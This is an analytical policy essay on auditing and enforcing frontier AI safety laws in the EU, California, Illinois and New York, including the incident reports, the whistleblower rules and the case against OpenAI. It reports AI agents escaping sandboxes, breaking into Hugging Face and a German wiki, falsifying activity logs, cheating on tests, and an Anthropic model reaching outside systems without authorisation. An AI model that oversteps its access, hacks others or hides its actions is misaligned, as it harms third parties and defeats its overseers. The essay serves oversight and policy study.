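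Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible, but guessed that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to benefit from demand for audits. But the estimated costs are modest for the companies concerned. For a developer at the state laws' revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

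None of the four laws specifies an assurance level, so the public could mistake a level 1 audit for a level 3 audit, especially if the developer publishes only the favourable conclusion.

### The EU's first requests

In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request information from developers, and Article 92 lets it evaluate their models. Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026, which Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes as the end of a grace period.

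The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler describes the approach before that date as "very cooperative". The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

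The Commission hasn't published the questions, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered:

- how developers protect their models, both digitally and physically, from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
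- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose those that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the safety questions. She said some developers didn't get them because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

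Developers have to answer the Commission's requests. If a developer doesn't, the Commission can send a further request, and ignoring that request can lead to a fine. The word "simple" in the title probably means that the August requests were the first of these two steps.

The questions about outside evaluators are the most useful for checking compliance with the Code of Practice. A developer's contracts and access records can show whether testers had access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, as the Code requires. Documents can also show which protections against theft are in place. Documents are weaker evidence about monitoring, because a company can describe its monitoring system accurately and still not know how much misuse it misses.

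Later requests concerned particular incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying an October Euronews report, describes two from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

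In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

All of these steps were requests for information, so the AI Office still depended on what the developers wrote. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computation and test results. Article 92 provides the legal power for some of this verification. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman pointed to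 that power in September. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. If the AI Office's own test contradicted a developer's answer, the Office would have much stronger evidence than another round of questions could provide.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire and pay a private auditor to check their compliance. The requirement applies every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit report, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

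The Illinois General Assembly required the auditor's report to include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff enough authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
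- the lead auditor's signature

DLA Piper notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls". Under the law's text, the audit covers only the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related statements, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would examine how a developer handles incidents if its framework describes a procedure, but wouldn't necessarily check whether it reported each incident to the state within 72 hours.

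Under the independence rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier-model safety. These rules don't prevent a developer from choosing the auditor it expects to be most lenient.

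The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. It is unclear whether "materials" include the model. A developer could argue that the auditor needs only records to check whether it followed its framework, and for many of the framework's promises this would be true. An auditor who wanted to repeat a capability test would find it harder to argue for access to the model. The law therefore allows something close to a level 2 audit, but a developer and an accommodating auditor could probably satisfy it with much less.

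Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency-management agency and Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify the redactions only as far as those same concerns permit.

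DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report. The two authorities can request access only to a version "with redactions". However, the law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might sometimes have one.

Redactions could hide the most important findings. If the auditor discovers a copy of the weights on a server without the encryption that the framework promises, the developer has breached the framework. But a thief could also exploit this weakness, so the developer has a legitimate security reason to redact the finding. The Attorney General might see only a blank paragraph with a note about cybersecurity. The developer would find it harder to justify redacting the overall verdict on compliance. A court could probably order the developer to hand over the full report during a lawsuit,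 but the Attorney General would first need a reason to sue.

### Auditing without agreed standards

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have written detailed standards for planning the work, gathering evidence and reporting an opinion. There are no agreed equivalents for frontier AI safety.

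Opponents used this to argue against the bill. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that in May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Legislators then added rules on who may audit, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that the bill would require "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that another trade group, Chamber of Progress, called the audits "all liability and no standards". OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to undergo the audits, supported the bill.

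General auditing standards explain how to audit, and much of that applies to any subject. An auditor can plan a sample, keep records and refuse to rely on unsupported statements when checking either inventory or cyber tests. Financial auditing also has rules for when a company withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow that precedent and draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

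General standards also suit the Illinois audit better than many other AI audits, because the main question is whether the developer followed its own framework. However, those standards don't define which deviations are "material". A financial auditor can judge whether an error is material by comparing it with the company's profits. But if the outside specialists left after 19 days instead of 20, one AI auditor might ignore the missing day and another might report it as a material deviation, and neither would be clearly wrong. Vague promises in the framework make this judgement even harder. The law also doesn't specify how confident the auditor must be. Auditors in other industries distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, and an Illinois auditor could usefully do the same in its report.

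Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028. If two audit firms examined the same developer separately, comparing their findings would show where auditors disagree and which terms most need a common definition.

California's legislature passed a stricter version of this system, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required annual audits from January 2026. Developers would have published a redacted audit report, as in Illinois, but would also have had to give the Attorney General the full version on request. The bill exempted the full version from public-records requests.

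SB 1047 would also have addressed the missing standards by having a state agency issue binding audit rules by January 2027 and update them every year. The Attorney General could have sought penalties from auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules. The first audits might still have taken place before the rules existed, and the agency would have had no more scientific agreement to draw on than anyone else. But someone would have had the authority to settle disagreements between auditors over what a term meant.

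The bill would also have made the audit itself easier. Developers would have had to write safety protocols objective and specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, and to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. An Illinois auditor has to work with whatever level of detail the developer chose.

### How many findings would be right?

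Even a fairly accurate audit can produce many false findings. Suppose a developer has 100 separate duties under the law and its own framework and has breached 10 of them. An auditor who catches 80 percent of the breaches but wrongly flags 10 percent of the duties the developer met would report 17 breaches, 9 of them false.

| | Flagged as a breach | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached | 8 | 2 | 10 |
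| Met | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The auditor reports 17 breaches, of which only 8 are real. It detects 8 of the 10 duties the developer breached but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 it met. The false findings outnumber the real ones, despite the auditor's low error rate, because the developer met far more duties than it breached. Reported breaches would be even less reliable for a more compliant company. If the developer had breached only 2 of the 100 duties, the same auditor would report about 11 breaches, and fewer than 2 would be real.

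The developer did better on the duties that the auditor didn't flag, meeting 81 of 83, or 98 percent. But someone who assumed without an audit that the developer had met every duty would have been right for 90 percent of them.

A more cautious auditor could flag only clear cases. If it caught half of the breaches and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the compliant cases, it would report about 6 breaches, of which about 5 would be real, and miss the other 5. An auditor that wants the developer to hire it again has a reason to prefer missing breaches over raising false alarms.

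A regulator can get more reliable results by treating findings as leads and checking them with stronger evidence. If a second examination of the 17 findings had the same error rates as the first, it would confirm about 7 of them, and nearly 90 percent of those would be real, but it would also wrongly dismiss one or two real breaches. This improvement depends on the second examiner making different mistakes. If the false findings came from vague wording in the framework, another auditor who read it the same way would repeat them.

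The developer should also be able to respond before publication, because the law requires it to publish the findings even if some are wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without letting the company influence the conclusions. The developer's response would fit well in the Illinois report's explanation of each deviation. The 30-day deadline starts when the developer receives the report, so auditors should settle factual disputes before they deliver it.

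### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Their training methods would be valuable to competitors, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen. An auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Privacy law can also restrict access to training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

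When one company considers buying another, it often has a "clean team" review sensitive records in a "clean room", a closed physical or digital space. Members of the team take no part in decisions where what they learn would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer can take similar precautions by having auditors work at its offices on monitored computers and dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything. Confidentiality agreements can make auditors liable for leaks. These measures address most of the confidentiality concerns about documents and interviews.

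Model access is riskier, but an auditor rarely needs to take a copy of the model. It can run tests inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that hides its contents even from the computer's operator. This lets the auditor test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

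Security measures can also weaken an audit. Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing anything from the premises. An auditor who can't keep notes may be unable to defend a finding if the developer disputes it months later. A better rule would let the auditor keep its working papers in a locked room at the developer's offices, where the developer couldn't alter them.

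The law doesn't specify who decides whether a restriction goes too far. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid independent mediation for such disputes. Without it, an auditor's main leverage is to describe the restriction in the methods section of its report or refuse to sign. Refusing would put pressure on the developer, which faces a penalty if it doesn't get an audit.

The state could have been given access to the full report under the same precautions. An official could read it at the developer's offices without taking a copy, which would protect the details from public-records requests and a hack of the state's computers. Illinois lets developers impose these conditions on their auditors but does not give its own officials the right to read the full report there.

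## Finding breaches between audits

Illinois will require yearly audits, but a developer may update its models every month. A breach that begins on a random day will be six months old, on average, when the next audit starts, and by then the developer may have replaced the model involved half a dozen times. Auditors can search old records only if someone kept them. They may also concentrate on models that customers use, but the best-documented breakout of 2026 mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

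Between audits, authorities depend on people who already know that something went wrong. Developers have to report certain incidents, employees can report their employer, and customers, victims and researchers can complain.

### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 requires developers to report every "critical safety incident". AGORA's text of the law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
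- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing injury or death.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception.

Only the last kind can occur without harm. Late amendments limited some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Assembly analysis. The law's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident slightly more widely and also counts a theft of weights that damages property, so the same theft could qualify under one chapter and not another.

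The deadlines differ more than the definitions. The EU figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours |
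| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

In California, an incident report only has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The European Commission also expects developers to explain precisely what they will do about the problem.

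### The Hugging Face break-in

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing research models in computer environments meant to be isolated. In late May one of its teams saw an AI agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the May finding was, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

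Within days, agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a hacking test. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company had told the police and found no sign of tampering with its public models, but it didn't know whose AI was responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to link their company to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and later added that the agents had used four accounts on other online services.

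OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, sooner than a 72-hour deadline would have required. The longer delay came earlier, when seven or eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and the alert.

California officials took the view that the state had no right to a report on the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. The law's definition explains his answer but also leaves room to doubt it.

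| Part of the definition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights, causing death or injury | Agents took data and credentials, and nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
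| Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

The second row shows that California set a high threshold for harm. The attack involved two of the kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk, and the only requirement it didn't meet was the amount of harm.

The fourth row is a closer call than Snow's answer suggests, because faking activity logs looks like an attempt to defeat the developer's monitoring. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

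The argument then depends on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could say that cheating on a test is far from killing 50 people. An authority could answer that models able to do this to Hugging Face might do far more damage to a hospital network. SB 53 gives no way to settle this. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings on the agents' behaviour. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's Attorney General opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

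In the EU, the difficulty was whether the AI Act applied to the model, rather than the amount of harm. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody has settled how the Act treats a model that leaves a closed test by itself. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

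The exemption is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because that model had already been released, although OpenAI was testing it with reduced refusals. Timing also limited what the Commission could do. The disclosure came days before its enforcement powers began, and its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

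### What a wider definition would catch

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Its proposal, described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), would extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

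This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover a second case, in which OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and made more than 18,000 posts there, because a public wiki holds little confidential information. It might also miss what OpenAI's team saw in May, before the agents had attacked anyone else.

A wider rule could require a report whenever a model, in training, testing or use, does any of these things without permission:

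- enters or alters a computer system that belongs to someone else, or takes data from it
- reaches the internet or another network from which the developer meant to isolate it
- hides or falsifies records of what it did

None of these requires an injury or a minimum loss. The first would have covered Hugging Face and probably the wiki, and the second would have covered the events of late May. Under California's 15-day deadline, the state would have received a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This assumes the team that noticed the problem would have known they had to report it, which is more likely if the rule is plain.

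Requiring developers to report every time a model gets round a restriction would produce many false alarms. Models sometimes cheat in tests, as AISI found, and many cheats involve getting round a restriction. If a developer carries out 500,000 test runs a month and a model gets round a restriction in one run out of 1,000, the developer would file 500 reports a month, mostly about models that opened a file they shouldn't have.

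Permission is also hard to define. If an agent uses a password that a customer left in a folder, the customer may or may not have wanted that. Some testers also ask a model to escape. KQED describes a researcher who challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The escape should be exempt because the researcher asked for it, but the extra step should count.

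California's emergency office reasonably says that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. A sensible compromise would require developers to report within days if a model affected anyone outside the company or reached an outside network, and to send a monthly count of contained events with a few examples. The authority could then see a rising trend without reading 500 reports.

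### Employees who report their employer

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety team member clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains servers and notices odd traffic probably doesn't. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

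Covered employees may report problems to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix them. The list leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports.

The subject matter is also restricted to cases where employees have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the frontier-model law or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. An OpenAI employee who saw agents reaching the internet in May would have struggled to show such a risk, since nothing pointed to 50 casualties. If the event wasn't reportable, the company didn't break the reporting rule by keeping quiet about it. The employee might still have shown that the company was ignoring its own safety framework, but would have needed to know it well.

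The law gives fairly strong protection to the employees it does cover. Developers may not punish them for reporting or use contracts to silence them. An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can order a developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee every month, and tell their directors about disclosures every quarter, except any director the employee accuses.

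Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards. The co-sponsor Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final changes, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The criticism of the law's coverage is fair, though "illusion" is too harsh for a law with these court remedies. The person who notices early signs of trouble is often whoever is looking at the logs, and may not work in safety. Employees the AI law doesn't cover have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law to a government agency and so is less help to someone who has seen something dangerous but legal.

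EU law protects more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority, and they can go public if earlier reports brought no adequate response or the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Office has also had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But member states' courts and authorities enforce the directive's protections, so those protections may do little for someone fired by a Californian company in San Francisco, where much of the industry works.

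### Customers, victims and watchdogs

Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a right to complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the AI Act. They must identify the developer, describe the facts and say which provision they think it broke. These companies are well placed to notice some problems. If a bank's chatbot starts answering requests it refused last week, the bank may know before any authority that the developer has weakened a safeguard.

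Hugging Face was a victim, and Article 89 gives victims no right to complain. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, but the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so the national authority would have to pass the complaint on. Hugging Face also couldn't have named the developer at first. Victims often know what happened to them but not whose model did it, while the developer may know that a model got out but not where it went. An authority that receives reports from both can match them.

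Cal OES, California's emergency office, runs a confidential portal where both developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. It must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The public's reports are worth reading, because outside researchers discovered the German wiki case. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the case for weeks before acknowledging it on 5 September. The company has since filed an incident report with the European Commission, which won't say when it received the report. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

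Watchdog groups can find breaches by comparing published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI rejected that interpretation but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's second complaint, made in September, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The second complaint is easier to resolve because an investigator only has to check whether the assessments exist. Neither method would have revealed what happened inside OpenAI's test environment.

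### Sorting the reports

An authority can't investigate every report, so it has to decide quickly which ones deserve attention. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider this one of California's important early choices.

The authority should handle a report first if the harm may be continuing, for instance because the model is still running or a stolen password still works. A report is also urgent if it describes effects outside the developer's own systems, or if evidence might disappear, such as logs that the company deletes after 30 days. First-hand accounts with dates and records deserve more weight than rumours. The authority shouldn't rank reports by harm alone, because the Hugging Face case would have looked harmless in May.

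Even rough sorting helps a small office find serious reports. Suppose it receives 400 reports a month, eight of them serious, and has the staff to investigate 100. Picking 100 at random would catch two of the serious ones on average. If a quick first reading flags 90 percent of the serious reports and 20 percent of the rest, the office would have about 86 to investigate, including about seven of the eight serious ones. It can use its remaining capacity to investigate a random selection of unflagged reports, since otherwise it would never learn what the first reading misses.

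Related reports should also be kept together. In the Hugging Face case, the owners of the four other accounts might each have reported a minor misuse of a password. None of those reports would have looked urgent alone, but someone reading them alongside Hugging Face's would have seen signs of a single large operation.

### When few reports arrive

A low number of incidents in California's first annual summary could mean that developers are careful, or that they don't look for incidents, don't think theirs qualify or don't report them.

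Suppose one developer has 40 incidents in a year. It notices 20, decides that four of those are reportable and reports three. Another developer has four incidents, notices them all, decides that all four are reportable and also reports three. The published figures would be the same, although the first developer had ten times as many incidents.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta to report the incidents they disclosed in 2026, according to Mission Local. California could therefore publish a count of zero reported incidents for a year in which all three developers admitted that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Developers that have disclosed no incidents may still have had some, as KQED points out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was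 complying with SB 53.

An authority can estimate how many incidents it doesn't know about by comparing reports from independent sources. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. If developers report 12 incidents, outsiders and whistleblowers find 10, and 4 appear on both lists, then the second group found a third of the developers' 12. Its 10 incidents are therefore probably about a third of the total, which would be around 30. The two lists contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 would remain unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous cases.

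Authorities could also require a developer with no incidents to report to say so in a signed statement every quarter, and to list the training runs and tests it monitored. The list would help authorities judge the statement, which would deserve much less trust from a developer that monitors a tenth of its tests than from one that monitors them all. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning, for example, did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got in.

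## Proving a breach and choosing a sanction

An incident report or a complaint gives an authority a reason to investigate. To punish a developer, the authority also has to prove a breach and choose a sanction. In California, New York and Illinois, the Attorney General has to persuade a court. In the EU, the European Commission decides itself, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

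### What the enforcer has to show

| Alleged breach | What the enforcer has to show | Best evidence | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | The law covers the developer, and the developer did not publish a required item | The developer's website, revenue and training computation | The law does not cover this developer or model |
| False statement | The statement was materially false or misleading | Internal records from the same date | Staff reasonably believed it |
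| Departure from the developer's own framework | The framework promised a step in these circumstances, and the developer skipped it | The framework in force at the time, test results, logs | The promise meant something else |
| Inadequate reduction of risk | The remaining risk was higher than the law allows | Tests, risk assessments, expert opinion | The law sets no limit, and other experts disagree |

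An authority can easily prove that a document is missing once it has shown that the law applies. A developer can also challenge the duty itself. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block a different Californian law, which requires developers to disclose what their training data contains. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

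To prove that a developer made a false statement, the enforcer needs to know what the developer knew at the time. Suppose a developer announces on 1 June that its testers found no serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but an internal memo from 28 May lists two. The memo proves that the statement was false, but SB 53's good-faith exemption might still protect the developer if the person who wrote the announcement never saw the memo. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish the announcement without asking the testers. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the developer has to prove its good faith or the state has to disprove it.

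### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A departure from a framework can be hard to prove even when both sides agree on most of the facts. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time applied its framework's "High" rating for cybersecurity risk. The framework requires safeguards to prevent models with this rating from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

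OpenAI answered that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It also said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

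The two readings require different evidence. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, the state only has to show that OpenAI rated the model High and left out the safeguards. A judge could settle that without any expertise in AI. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This is relevant, but a high score on those tasks doesn't show that a model has whatever degree of autonomy the framework refers to.

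Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they tend to read an unclear penalty law in favour of the accused, here OpenAI. A framework resembles both a contract and a penalty law, because the company writes it and the state can punish a breach. The contract principle seems the better fit, since OpenAI could have fixed its own wording before the release, and developers already have enough reasons to write vague promises.

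One argument for some leniency, though, is that if an enforcer treats a cautious rating as the first step in proving a breach, the next developer may wait for definitive evidence before giving a model a high rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company rated the model High without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a precaution, and that it added automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. These measures mainly address misuse by customers, so they don't answer the complaint about a model that deceives its own developer.

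The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### When the charge is too little safety

Of the four laws, only the EU AI Act directly requires developers to reduce risk to an adequate level. Suppose the AI Office believes a model helps cyberattackers too much. In its experts' trial, 5 percent of volunteers complete a simulated attack without the model and 15 percent with it. The developer's experts use different volunteers and tools and find an increase from 5 to 7 percent.

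The judges first have to decide which trial was closer to real conditions. They are not specialists, and each side will have chosen credible experts who support its case. If the judges accept the AI Office's figure, they still have to decide whether an increase of 10 percentage points is too much, which more expertise won't settle. With an agreed threshold of, say, 8 points, the experts would argue only about the measurement.

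The outcome also depends on who has to prove what, and how convincingly. In most US civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example, a model solved 55 of 100 attack tasks, and its developer had promised extra safeguards at 50 percent. The score is one standard error above the threshold. If nothing else is known about the model, the chance that its true success rate is above 50 percent is roughly 84 percent.

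| Who must prove what | Result with a score of 55 out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The authority, that the rate is more likely than not above 50 percent | The authority wins |
| The authority, with 95 percent confidence | The developer wins |
| The developer, that the rate is more likely than not below 50 percent | The authority wins |

A test that scientists would call inconclusive can therefore be enough for a civil court. The 84 percent accounts only for chance in which tasks were in the test, so the authority would still have to show that the tasks were realistic and that the model didn't cheat.

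In the EU, it is less clear how the burden of proof is divided. A developer that doesn't follow the Code of Practice must first make its own case that it complies. But the Commission can fine the developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". A developer could therefore fail to convince the AI Office that its model is safe enough, while the AI Office still lacks the evidence to fine it.

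The accused must also have had fair notice, meaning that it could have known in advance what the law prohibited. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had decided only after the broadcasts that a single expletive or a moment of nudity could break its rules. The Court left the regulator free to apply the stricter policy to later broadcasts. US courts usually allow more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law, but a developer could still argue that no one had told it where the limit was.

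EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. The AI Office can argue that developers had a year between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement. The lawyer Mätzler takes the first information requests as a sign that the Office expects developers to have used that year to prepare their documents and either sign the Code or find another way to comply. This gives developers good notice that they must assess their risks, but much weaker notice that a 10-point increase in successful attacks is unacceptable.

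### California's case against OpenAI

California's response to the Hugging Face break-in is the main US test of these problems. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had already written to OpenAI in early August, telling it to keep everything related to the attack. Without such a letter, logs may disappear before anyone has the authority to demand them.

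Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, under a section of its deceptive trade practices law, which is much older than any AI law (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). According to Gizmodo (2026), the state wanted all documents about the attack and the tests that led to it, details of every employee involved in training the model, and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand. Those names could be especially valuable, because a warning that managers ignored would help to show that the company knew about the danger.

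California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into OpenAI in early September. His office already had specific promises to compare with the company's conduct. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report.

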